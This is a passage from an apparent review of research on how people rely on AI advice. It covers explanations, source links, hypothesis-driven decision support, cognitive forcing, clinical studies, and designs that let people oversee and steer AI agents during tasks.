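The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and doing it with an explanation as well, for fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower amount until participants had little preference between the two options. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for the line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

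This account suggests that over-reliance is more a choice that a designer can influence than a fixed bias. But the simulated AI was unusually helpful, because its explanations always exposed its mistakes. When a language model gives a wrong answer, its rationale may contain no visible error. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes, which could have made them more willing to check than someone processing insurance claims.

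### Sources and contradictions

Questions of fact are closer than mazes to what people ask a chatbot. For these, a link to a source can let a person check the answer, as the line in the maze did. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, and Theta was right on half of them. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

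On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the recovery rate is 100% minus the percentage of wrong answers that people accept. The last column uses this rate in the accuracy formula.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
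| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as Fok and Weld would predict. Still, people with sources did only slightly better than chance, which was 50% on these questions. If Theta were right more than about 75% of the time and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation alone would lead to more correct answers than the sources alone.

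Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of this gap may exist because careful people click more. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. Even among those who clicked, 63% of answers agreed with Theta when it was wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. For a link to correct a chatbot's error, people have to open the page, find the right sentence and believe it over the chatbot.

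Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

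A contradiction is easy to find because the reader needs no outside knowledge. But as with the bad line in the maze, failing to find one doesn't show that the answer is right. In this experiment, nine of the twelve wrong answers came with perfectly consistent explanations.

### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

The three studies by Cohen and colleagues tested the theory more recently, using rationales written by language models. Two of the studies used visual puzzles in which the solver has to choose the missing panel of a 3 × 3 grid of shapes from eight options.

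In the first study, each student solved up to 16 puzzles, half explained with a heat map and half with a rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation made them more confident (p = 0.010), but the small change in their accuracy was well within chance (p = 0.96), so the explanations did not help them check the AI's answers.

In the second study, students who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5% of the puzzles right. With a heat map, a rationale or the AI's probabilities added, students got 55.0%, 57.0% and 60.5% right, respectively. None of these scores was significantly higher than the score with the answer alone.

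The rationale group corrected far fewer of the AI's errors than the probability group, 13 out of 80 against 30 out of 80. This difference doesn't establish that the rationales hid the errors, because the two groups worked on different puzzles and got their answers from different AI systems. The rationale group's answers came from Claude, and the probability group's came from an image-processing network called DCNet. Each student saw only four wrong answers, and the ones in the probability group may have been easier to spot.

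In the third study, each student answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. Its rationales raised accuracy by 24 points over its answers alone. By the accuracy formula, students with rationales gained 0.60 × (89.2 − 62.5) = 16 points by accepting more of the right answers and 0.40 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 8 points by correcting more of the wrong ones. If the rationales had only been persuasive, these students should have corrected fewer wrong answers than the others. However, each group had only 20 students. The group with rationales corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, and the group without them corrected 22 of 80.

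Cohen and colleagues presented these results differently in an earlier version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*. In the abstract, they claimed that rationales on the puzzles "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors, and that showing probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy than explanations did. The comparisons between groups don't support the second claim.

The researchers calculated the highest score in the puzzle study, 69.5%, for a hypothetical policy that used the AI's answer whenever its top probability led the next by more than ten percentage points, and a student's answer otherwise. The earlier version tested this policy as though it were a sixth group, although the policy's student answers came from the probability group. The later version treats it only as a benchmark. The earlier version also gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy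 in both the puzzle and LSAT studies, so at least some of them are probably copying errors.

The LSAT result is a problem for Fok and Weld, who labelled rationales for logic questions uncheckable. Their label referred to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where short arguments written by a researcher did not improve accuracy, but ChatGPT-5's rationales improved it by a wide margin.

The theory could still hold if checkability depends on the particular text and reader, and these rationales were easier to check. The way Cohen and colleagues produced them gives this some support. Their prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to explain each of the four answer choices in one or two sentences and say how it related to the argument. A student who could compare all four was like someone who sees a route to every exit of the maze. Cohen and colleagues themselves point to the format. A written account of a logical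 argument is in words, like the question, but a reader has to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes before comparing it with the puzzle. The written directions in the maze experiments required similar extra work.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody proposed them before seeing the result. If researchers judge whether a rationale is checkable by whether it helped, no experiment could count against the theory. To avoid this, they would have to measure the effort of checking separately, for example by timing how long people take to decide whether an answer is right with and without the explanation. The maze experiments come close, since the researchers varied the format and difficulty and predicted most of the effects in advance. These experiments are better evidence for the theory than the list of 29 results.

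In the LSAT study, a rationale may also have taught the student how to approach the question, so that she solved it herself instead of checking the AI's answer. Accuracy alone cannot show which she did, because solving and checking would both raise the agreement rate and the recovery rate.

### A proof that people can check but not yet follow

A person can verify an answer without sharing much understanding with whoever produced it. The manager in the sales-report example could check every total against the company's records and find no errors, but the report would still cover the wrong year because the agent had answered a question she hadn't meant to ask.

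In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted all of it in about 28 minutes.

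The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The programs could confirm that each step followed, but people had to make sure that the final statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. They relied on a version of the statement that experts in number theory had already examined, which required those experts to understand the question but not the proof.

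Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining it in ordinary language. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) has drafted a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

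The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will not pay based on the computer check alone, because its rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof.

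## Evidence for and against in place of a recommendation

Even an explanation that is easy to check usually starts from an answer the AI has already chosen. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, proposes leaving that answer out. A physician, for example, would choose which diagnoses to consider, and the system would give her evidence for and against each one. Miller calls this hypothesis-driven support, and he calls the usual design, in which the AI proposes an answer and may defend it, recommendation-driven support.

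### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends who have both shown excellent judgment. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives points for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but rarely offers an opinion. When Miller asked the audience of a talk to choose, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about software, since nobody in the audience had to make a decision with either kind of help.

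The proposal draws on an account of how people make difficult decisions through what the philosopher Charles Peirce called abductive reasoning. A person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against them, and provisionally accepts the one that fits best. Gary Klein's studies of experts describe a similar process, in which an early hunch guides the search for information and the information then changes the hunch. Miller argues that a recommendation disrupts this process because people fixate on the AI's hypothesis and neglect the others.

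He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This is a good reason to show people the evidence against each option, but a weaker reason to withhold the recommendation, because people could treat the AI's answer as the early conclusion and then try to disprove it.

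### What the person has to explain

When an AI recommends a diagnosis, the physician has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and why the AI gave that answer. Most explanations help the physician understand the AI's answer, but Miller wants the system to help the physician diagnose the patient instead.

| | Recommendation-driven | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|
| What the physician tries to explain | The AI's diagnosis | The patient's symptoms |
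| Possible explanations | Ways the AI could have reached it | Diseases |
| Evidence she uses | Information about the model | Findings for and against each disease |
| What she judges | Why the AI gave this diagnosis | How likely each disease is |

Miller sketches a program for diagnosing skin lesions. There are seven possible diagnoses, and the program highlights the three that seem plausible. If the physician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, its scarring, its position on the back and its occasional bleeding support that diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at the evidence on the other two diagnoses.

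An AI that highlights three of seven diagnoses has already made a judgment. If the right diagnosis is not among the three, the physician may never look at it, and if the AI highlights only one, it has in effect made a recommendation.

Miller intends the design for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better when the stakes are low, time is short or an organisation has to make many decisions. A bank that screens millions of card payments cannot ask someone to weigh the evidence on each one. The design also suits a choice between definite options better than ongoing work with an agent. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) follows Miller in arguing that reasoning tools should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that people use them while thinking and reach the conclusion themselves.

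Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer.

### Weight of evidence

To build such a system, designers need a way to calculate how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of how much likelier the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

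weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis true) / P(finding | hypothesis false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the finding makes no difference.

In an invented example, 20% of the patients who come to a clinic with a cough have pneumonia. One patient has a fever and a clear chest X-ray. With base-2 logarithms, each point of weight doubles or halves the odds.

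| Finding | How common with pneumonia | How common without it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 80% | 20% | 4 | +2 |
| Clear X-ray | 10% | 80% | 1/8 | −3 |

Before either finding, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4, and the logarithm of 1/4 is −2. Adding the weights gives

−2 + 2 − 3 = −3

which means odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%. The fever alone would have raised the probability to 50%.

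A recommendation-driven system would report that the patient probably does not have pneumonia, while a hypothesis-driven one would show the +2 and the −3. A physician who knows that the X-ray came too early in the illness to show an infection can then disregard the −3 and return to 50%. Le and colleagues build this into their formula by letting the person multiply each weight by the importance they give it. For example, a dermatologist can give zero importance to dense hair in a picture of a mole, even if the model treats it as strong evidence.

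Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent once we know whether the patient has pneumonia. Suppose the system also counts chills at +2, but in this clinic every patient with a fever has chills and no one else does, so the chills add no information. A system that adds both weights, before considering the X-ray, would put the probability of pneumonia at 80% when it should be 50%. People can double-count evidence in the same way when an AI repeats what they already know, but here the software makes the error.

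Hiding the recommendation also leaves the information behind it visible. Le and colleagues point out that if every option is equally likely beforehand, a system can recommend the one with the highest total weight. A user who adds up the weights will usually find out what the AI would have recommended.

The method can also work on images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin-cancer tool that finds visual features such as irregular pigmentation and gives each one a weight for or against the diagnosis the user selects. On 140 test images, the best version with weights scored 80.6 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and the ordinary image-recognition network underneath it scored 80.3. So a system can supply evidence in this form without becoming less accurate. The tests did not include dermatologists, so they don't show whether the evidence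 helps anyone make a diagnosis.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, count only a handful of attempts at such systems, and propose replacing separate weights with a network of arguments. In their example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments, and a user who disagrees can change the strength of any argument or add a new one. The software then ranks the treatments, with antiviral drugs and antibiotics tied at 0.40, ahead of an inhaler-type drug at 0.31. A ranking brings back some of what Miller wanted to avoid, because it puts one option first unless the top options tie.

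### The house-price experiments

Le and colleagues tested the weight-of-evidence design with 302 people online. For each of 12 houses, participants saw six features, such as age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among a low, a medium and a high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

One group saw the AI's predicted price and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. The hypothesis-driven group could look at the evidence for and against all three prices, but did not see the AI's prediction. Since two of the groups had no recommendation to accept, over-reliance and under-reliance here measure only whether people's answers matched the AI's.

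| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.2% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures the squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better score than either of the other two groups. They were much less likely than the recommendation group to repeat the AI's mistakes, but under-reliance rose by 6.6 percentage points, which was also significant. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

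People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction rejected far more of the AI's correct answers. In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Many of those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction ignored it and judged from the features of the house, having found it hard to use evidence without knowing what it was evidence for.

The written answers also show that when the evidence for a low and a medium price was about equally strong, people using the hypothesis-driven design noticed and fell back on their own knowledge of houses. But one house had a high price even though all the evidence favoured a medium one and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, so withholding the recommendation does not protect people when the evidence points to the wrong answer.

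Miller expected people to feel more in control with this design. In the main experiment, they rated their control about the same as the recommendation group did, and the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how much they liked the system. Le and colleagues suggest that people had no basis for comparison because each used only one design.

The experiment also gave the hypothesis-driven group evidence about two more prices when it removed the recommendation, so the group's better scores may have come from the extra evidence. If so, a system could show that evidence alongside a recommendation and perhaps get the same benefit.

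### How much evidence people require

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) included a group that had both. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some words misleadingly suggested other themes. The AI's advice, which GPT-4 had produced in advance, was right 70% of the time. People solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

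The researchers randomly assigned people to five designs: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, and the tools for exploring evidence but no recommendation.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. However, two people can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. If Laura and Sergio are looking for suspects in a large set of files, Laura may accuse innocent people while Sergio misses guilty ones. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory to separate this tendency from skill. In the word puzzles, the hit rate H is the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly accept. Two measures follow:

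sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell real themes from absent ones. The criterion is how much evidence they require before saying yes.

Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. Someone with 93% hits and 31% false alarms also has a sensitivity of 2, since Z gives 1.5 and −0.5, but their criterion is −0.5. Both people are equally good at telling the two kinds of puzzle apart, but the second says yes on weaker evidence.

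Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the designs, but the criterion did.

| Design | Change in criterion compared with no AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Exploration tools only | −0.09 | 0.137 |

All three designs with a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people required. Adding tools for exploring alternatives made no visible difference, which suggests that the recommendation was responsible. The drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also required less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten, while people without AI or with only the exploration tools did not.

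The evidence that the hypothesis-driven design avoids the shift is weaker. Its estimate is only 0.10 higher than the estimate for the recommendation alone, and each has a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. The hypothesis-driven design differs much more clearly from the explained recommendation.

It is also debatable whether the shift was harmful. Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias", but their model puts the baseline criterion at 1.16, which is very cautious, and lowering it by 0.34 to 0.82 still leaves people cautious. At a criterion of 1.16, someone with a sensitivity of 1 who judged 100 puzzles with the theme and 100 without it would find 25 themes and raise 5 false alarms. At 0.82, they would find 37 and raise 9, getting 128 puzzles right instead of 120. That is an improvement for word puzzles, but for a forensic analyst, four more false accusations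 might be worse than twelve more missed suspects.

People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift. Since they tested members of the public, this may not apply to professionals with years of practice deciding how much evidence is enough.

People who had only the exploration tools also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for people who had only a recommendation. Over 1,000 files, that difference would add almost five and a half hours to an analyst's work, and this experiment gives no reason to expect more correct answers.

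### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A related method keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such designs cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. Miller regards them as a version of Bluster that delays its recommendation, because the person still receives evidence about only one option.

The researchers showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. They analysed the answers of 199 people. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they saw the suggestion only after making an initial decision (which they could then revise), waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

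| Found the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who repeated its mistake from 64% to 48%. But even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and teams with and without forcing both remained well below the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

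If accuracy rose on the meals the AI got wrong but hardly changed overall, it must have fallen on the meals the AI got right, which were three quarters of the total. The figures imply that people found the ingredient in about 72% of these meals with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing, so making people think for themselves led them to reject some good advice.

People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, which could make such designs hard to introduce at work. On average, though, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that was not significant.

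Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the final choice of ingredients only for people who scored high on this trait. However, both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to replace, so only the result for final choices suggests that forcing mainly helps people who like thinking.

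### Clinicians comparing their judgment with a prediction

A hospital in Norway used a similar order when it tested an AI that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the project for 18 months, during which three clinicians used the system with nine infants. The developers could show the prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

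At first, the screen showed only a risk score. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the AI put the risk at 1%. One clinician, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what in the video had led to that score. The developers had expected requests for technical explanations of the model. But they had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same thing, so they added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds. The clinicians could then replay the parts with the highest risk.

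For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own. For the eighth, the AI predicted a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne's first thought was "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

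This system gave a prediction, so it wasn't hypothesis-driven in Miller's strict sense. But it let the clinicians test the prediction against their own reading of the same evidence, and they came to trust the system without an account of how the model worked. Sporsem and colleagues did not measure whether the graph made the clinicians' decisions more accurate, so it is unclear whether the clinicians were right to trust it. The researchers warn that clinicians who find a clenched fist in a high-risk part of the video may assume that the model reacted to the fist, when it may have reacted to something else. Replaying the videos also took extra time.

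### Decisions in an emergency

Emergency teams do not have that time. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such teams do better with a recommendation or with information alone. Thirty-five medical providers, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each provider heard 12 simulated cases. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and the provider had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

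In some cases, a screen displayed the findings as the recording mentioned them and marked the abnormal ones. In others, the screen also showed a risk level and a recommendation at the end. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

| Comparison | Ratio of the odds of a correct decision | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
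| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Only the version with recommendations was significantly better than no AI, which seems to count against withholding them. But the difference between the versions with and without recommendations was not significant.

The gain also may not have come from the recommendations. Many providers gave their final answer while the recording was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due to appear and 55% of the time when none was, although the screens were identical up to that point. Among answers given after the recording, the gap was smaller, at 68% and 65%. When a correct recommendation appeared in time, providers switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 203 decisions. Whether the recommendation was right or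 wrong had no significant effect on their accuracy.

The information screen was also a limited version of what Miller proposes. It listed findings but did not sort them into evidence for and against each treatment, so a provider who had already made up her mind could easily overlook the ones that didn't fit her decision. Several providers said a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and reconsider. Others ignored the recommendations, and some worried about the legal consequences of overruling one.

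### When the AI is much better than the person

Withholding an AI's answer seems likely to reduce accuracy if the AI is right far more often than the person. Miller's conditions for using the design cover the stakes, accountability and time available, but not how good the AI is compared with the person, even though losing a correct answer matters most when the stakes are high.

The experiments give a rough estimate of how accurate the AI can be before these designs do more harm than good. In the house-price study, the hypothesis-driven design made people about 21 percentage points less likely to match the AI's wrong answers, but about 7 points more likely to reject its right ones. Even if people had replaced every wrong answer they avoided with the correct one, the design would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. If they had found the correct price in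 half of those cases, the limit would be about 61%, the same as for the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing would help people find the right ingredient only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time.

These limits assume that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which they might not. A better AI would also supply better evidence, so people who followed the evidence would be right more often. The AI systems in these four experiments were right between 50% and 75% of the time, so the results don't directly show what happens with a much stronger one.

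Still, as a rough guide, the same assumption implies that with an AI that was right 95% of the time, people in the house-price study would get at most 79% of prices right with the recommendation and at most 74% without it. Withholding the recommendation would lower accuracy by about five points. Letting people overrule the AI at all would lower it by at least 16 points compared with the AI deciding alone, so in that situation the more important question is whether a person should be making the decision.

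There may be other reasons to keep a person in charge, such as legal responsibility or information about the case that the AI lacks. Miller suggests a design that might then limit the loss. The person explores the evidence and chooses an answer, and the system intervenes only if it disagrees strongly. A physician would not be told about diagnoses on which she and the AI agreed, but would get a warning if she was about to reject one that the AI rated as nearly certain. The designer would have to set the threshold for intervening high enough that the physician doesn't receive recommendations most of the time, but low enough that she is still warned about mistakes the AI could catch.

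## Sharing goals, plans and doubts while the work is under way

An AI helping a physician choose between diagnoses can set out its evidence before she decides. But an agent that works for an hour makes dozens of choices, many of which come up only after it has started. Collaborative transparency means showing goals, evidence, plans and doubts during such a task, while the other party can still change the outcome. In the sales-report example, the manager would see her agent's choice of dates before it emailed anyone.

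### State, reasons and expected results

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model of what an agent should show. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, makes sense of it and anticipates what will happen next. The model has one level of information for each of these three steps.

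| Level | What the agent shows | In the sales-report example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current state | Its goal, plan and progress | It is selecting records from January to December |
| 2. Reasons | Why it chose this, and within what limits | The request said "last year", which it took to mean the calendar year |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | The totals may not match the company's accounts |

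Level 1 is enough for a manager who checks the dates. Level 2 helps a manager who would not question "January to December", because it shows that there was a choice to make. The model covers only information, so an agent could provide all three levels without letting her change the dates.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. People directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. In three missions out of eight, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. People performed better and trusted the agent more as it showed more of the model's levels, and neither workload nor response times increased.

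An earlier experiment found no gain in performance. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues had 16 people play a computer game in which a person and an agent fetch six coloured blocks from a set of rooms in a fixed order. The players could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in their current room. The agent always reported what it found and what it was doing, such as going to a particular room. In one version it also gave its goal, such as looking for an orange block. Everyone played both versions.

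Teams took 596 seconds on average when the agent shared its goals and 593 seconds when it didn't (p = 0.95). People felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it shared its goals (6.1 against 5.1 out of 7, p = 0.030), but they rated their understanding of its reasons about the same. The researchers asked seven such questions. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 19% of the time.

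Both versions gave live updates, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding reasons to them. Harbers and colleagues point out that people could usually infer the reason from the action. The agent was also cooperative and could cope with people's mistakes, so people had little to correct. In the vehicle experiment, the agent was often wrong, and people had information they could use to see why. This may be why transparency helped there, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

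Explanations during a task can put people off. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) asked 44 people to set up a simulated computer network. Each person connected the cables while a researcher, posing as an AI and following a script, configured the devices. In one exercise the "AI" only announced when it started and finished a task. In the other it also displayed the commands it used and explained why.

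People rated the AI that explained itself as less trustworthy (1.77 against 1.96 out of 5, p = 0.04) and less competent (1.67 against 1.84, p = 0.02). They did not feel significantly more aware of its actions or better able to understand them. The AI asked half the participants for permission before every action and only told the other half what it would do. This made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

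These ratings are strangely low. On this scale 1 means "strongly disagree", so people would have had to find both versions of the AI untrustworthy and incompetent. If the researchers had accidentally reversed the scale, the results would favour the AI that explained itself. The paper also describes the more independent AI as significantly more competent, although its test found no significant difference (p = 0.23). The study therefore gives only weak evidence that explanations reduce trust, and it doesn't show whether they affected the quality of the work.

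Hauptman and colleagues also discuss a 2021 study by Rohan Paleja and colleagues in which people worked with an AI teammate in the building game Minecraft. Information about how the teammate made decisions improved novices' awareness of the situation and their performance, but a full decision tree overloaded them. Paleja and colleagues found that experts performed worse with this information, probably because reading it distracted them from a task they already knew how to do.

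### Ways for a person to step in

The experiments above mostly varied what people could see. Designers of AI agents have also developed ways for people to act on what they see.

| Design | What the AI shows | What the person can change | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | The steps it intends to take | Any step, before it runs | A vague or plausible plan can hide a mistake |
| Question before acting | A choice it has not settled | The answer | The AI may not detect that it has misunderstood |
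| Restated assumptions | Its reading of the request | Any wrong assumption | It may repeat the ambiguous wording |
| Checkpoint | Partial results | The remaining steps, and finished ones it can redo | People may approve without reading |
| Visible uncertainty | The parts most likely to be wrong | Which parts to check or redo | Some mistakes come with high confidence |
| Interruption and undo | Its current action and a record of changes | Whether it continues, and what it reverses | The action may be too fast or irreversible |

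*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit-card payment. A language-model agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, with people involved to varying degrees in each stage. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. However, people easily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong.

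Even a correct plan is weak evidence that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a plan is easier to check than a rationale, because software can compare its steps with a log of the agent's actions, while nobody can compare a model's stated reasons with its internal calculations so directly. If the sales agent planned to use records from April to March but queried the database from January, the mismatch would be easy to detect.

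A person may also want to revise a plan after the work has begun. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) developed Cocoa, a system for scientific research in which the plan is part of a shared document. A researcher can assign some steps to the agent and do others herself, then edit the plan as results come in. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, the agent was easier to steer with Cocoa than with a chat interface, and Cocoa was no harder to use. Seven researchers then tried it on their own projects. These studies show that scientists can work this way, but not that it leads to better science.

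Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI combines an editable plan with a pause button, requests for approval before risky actions, and a web browser that the user can take over. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested it on 162 questions that required web searches and other tools. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The simulated user was a language model with extra information about how to solve each task, so the test shows how much an agent can gain from a well-informed partner. Real users often won't know the answers to the agent's questions.

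Agents now ask such questions in ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of cases, it stops to offer a choice between approaches.

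Some form of human oversight covered 87% of the tool calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where more could go wrong. An agent can partly make up for this by asking questions, but only when it recognizes that it needs to. The sales agent would not have asked about the financial year if it had assumed that "last year" could mean only one thing.

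Restating assumptions can expose a misunderstanding that the agent has not detected. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* draws on interviews in which practitioners described asking a model to restate its assumptions, summarise the state of the task or point out what it was unsure of. The restatement has to be more specific than the request, just as the sales agent's plan had to include the actual dates.

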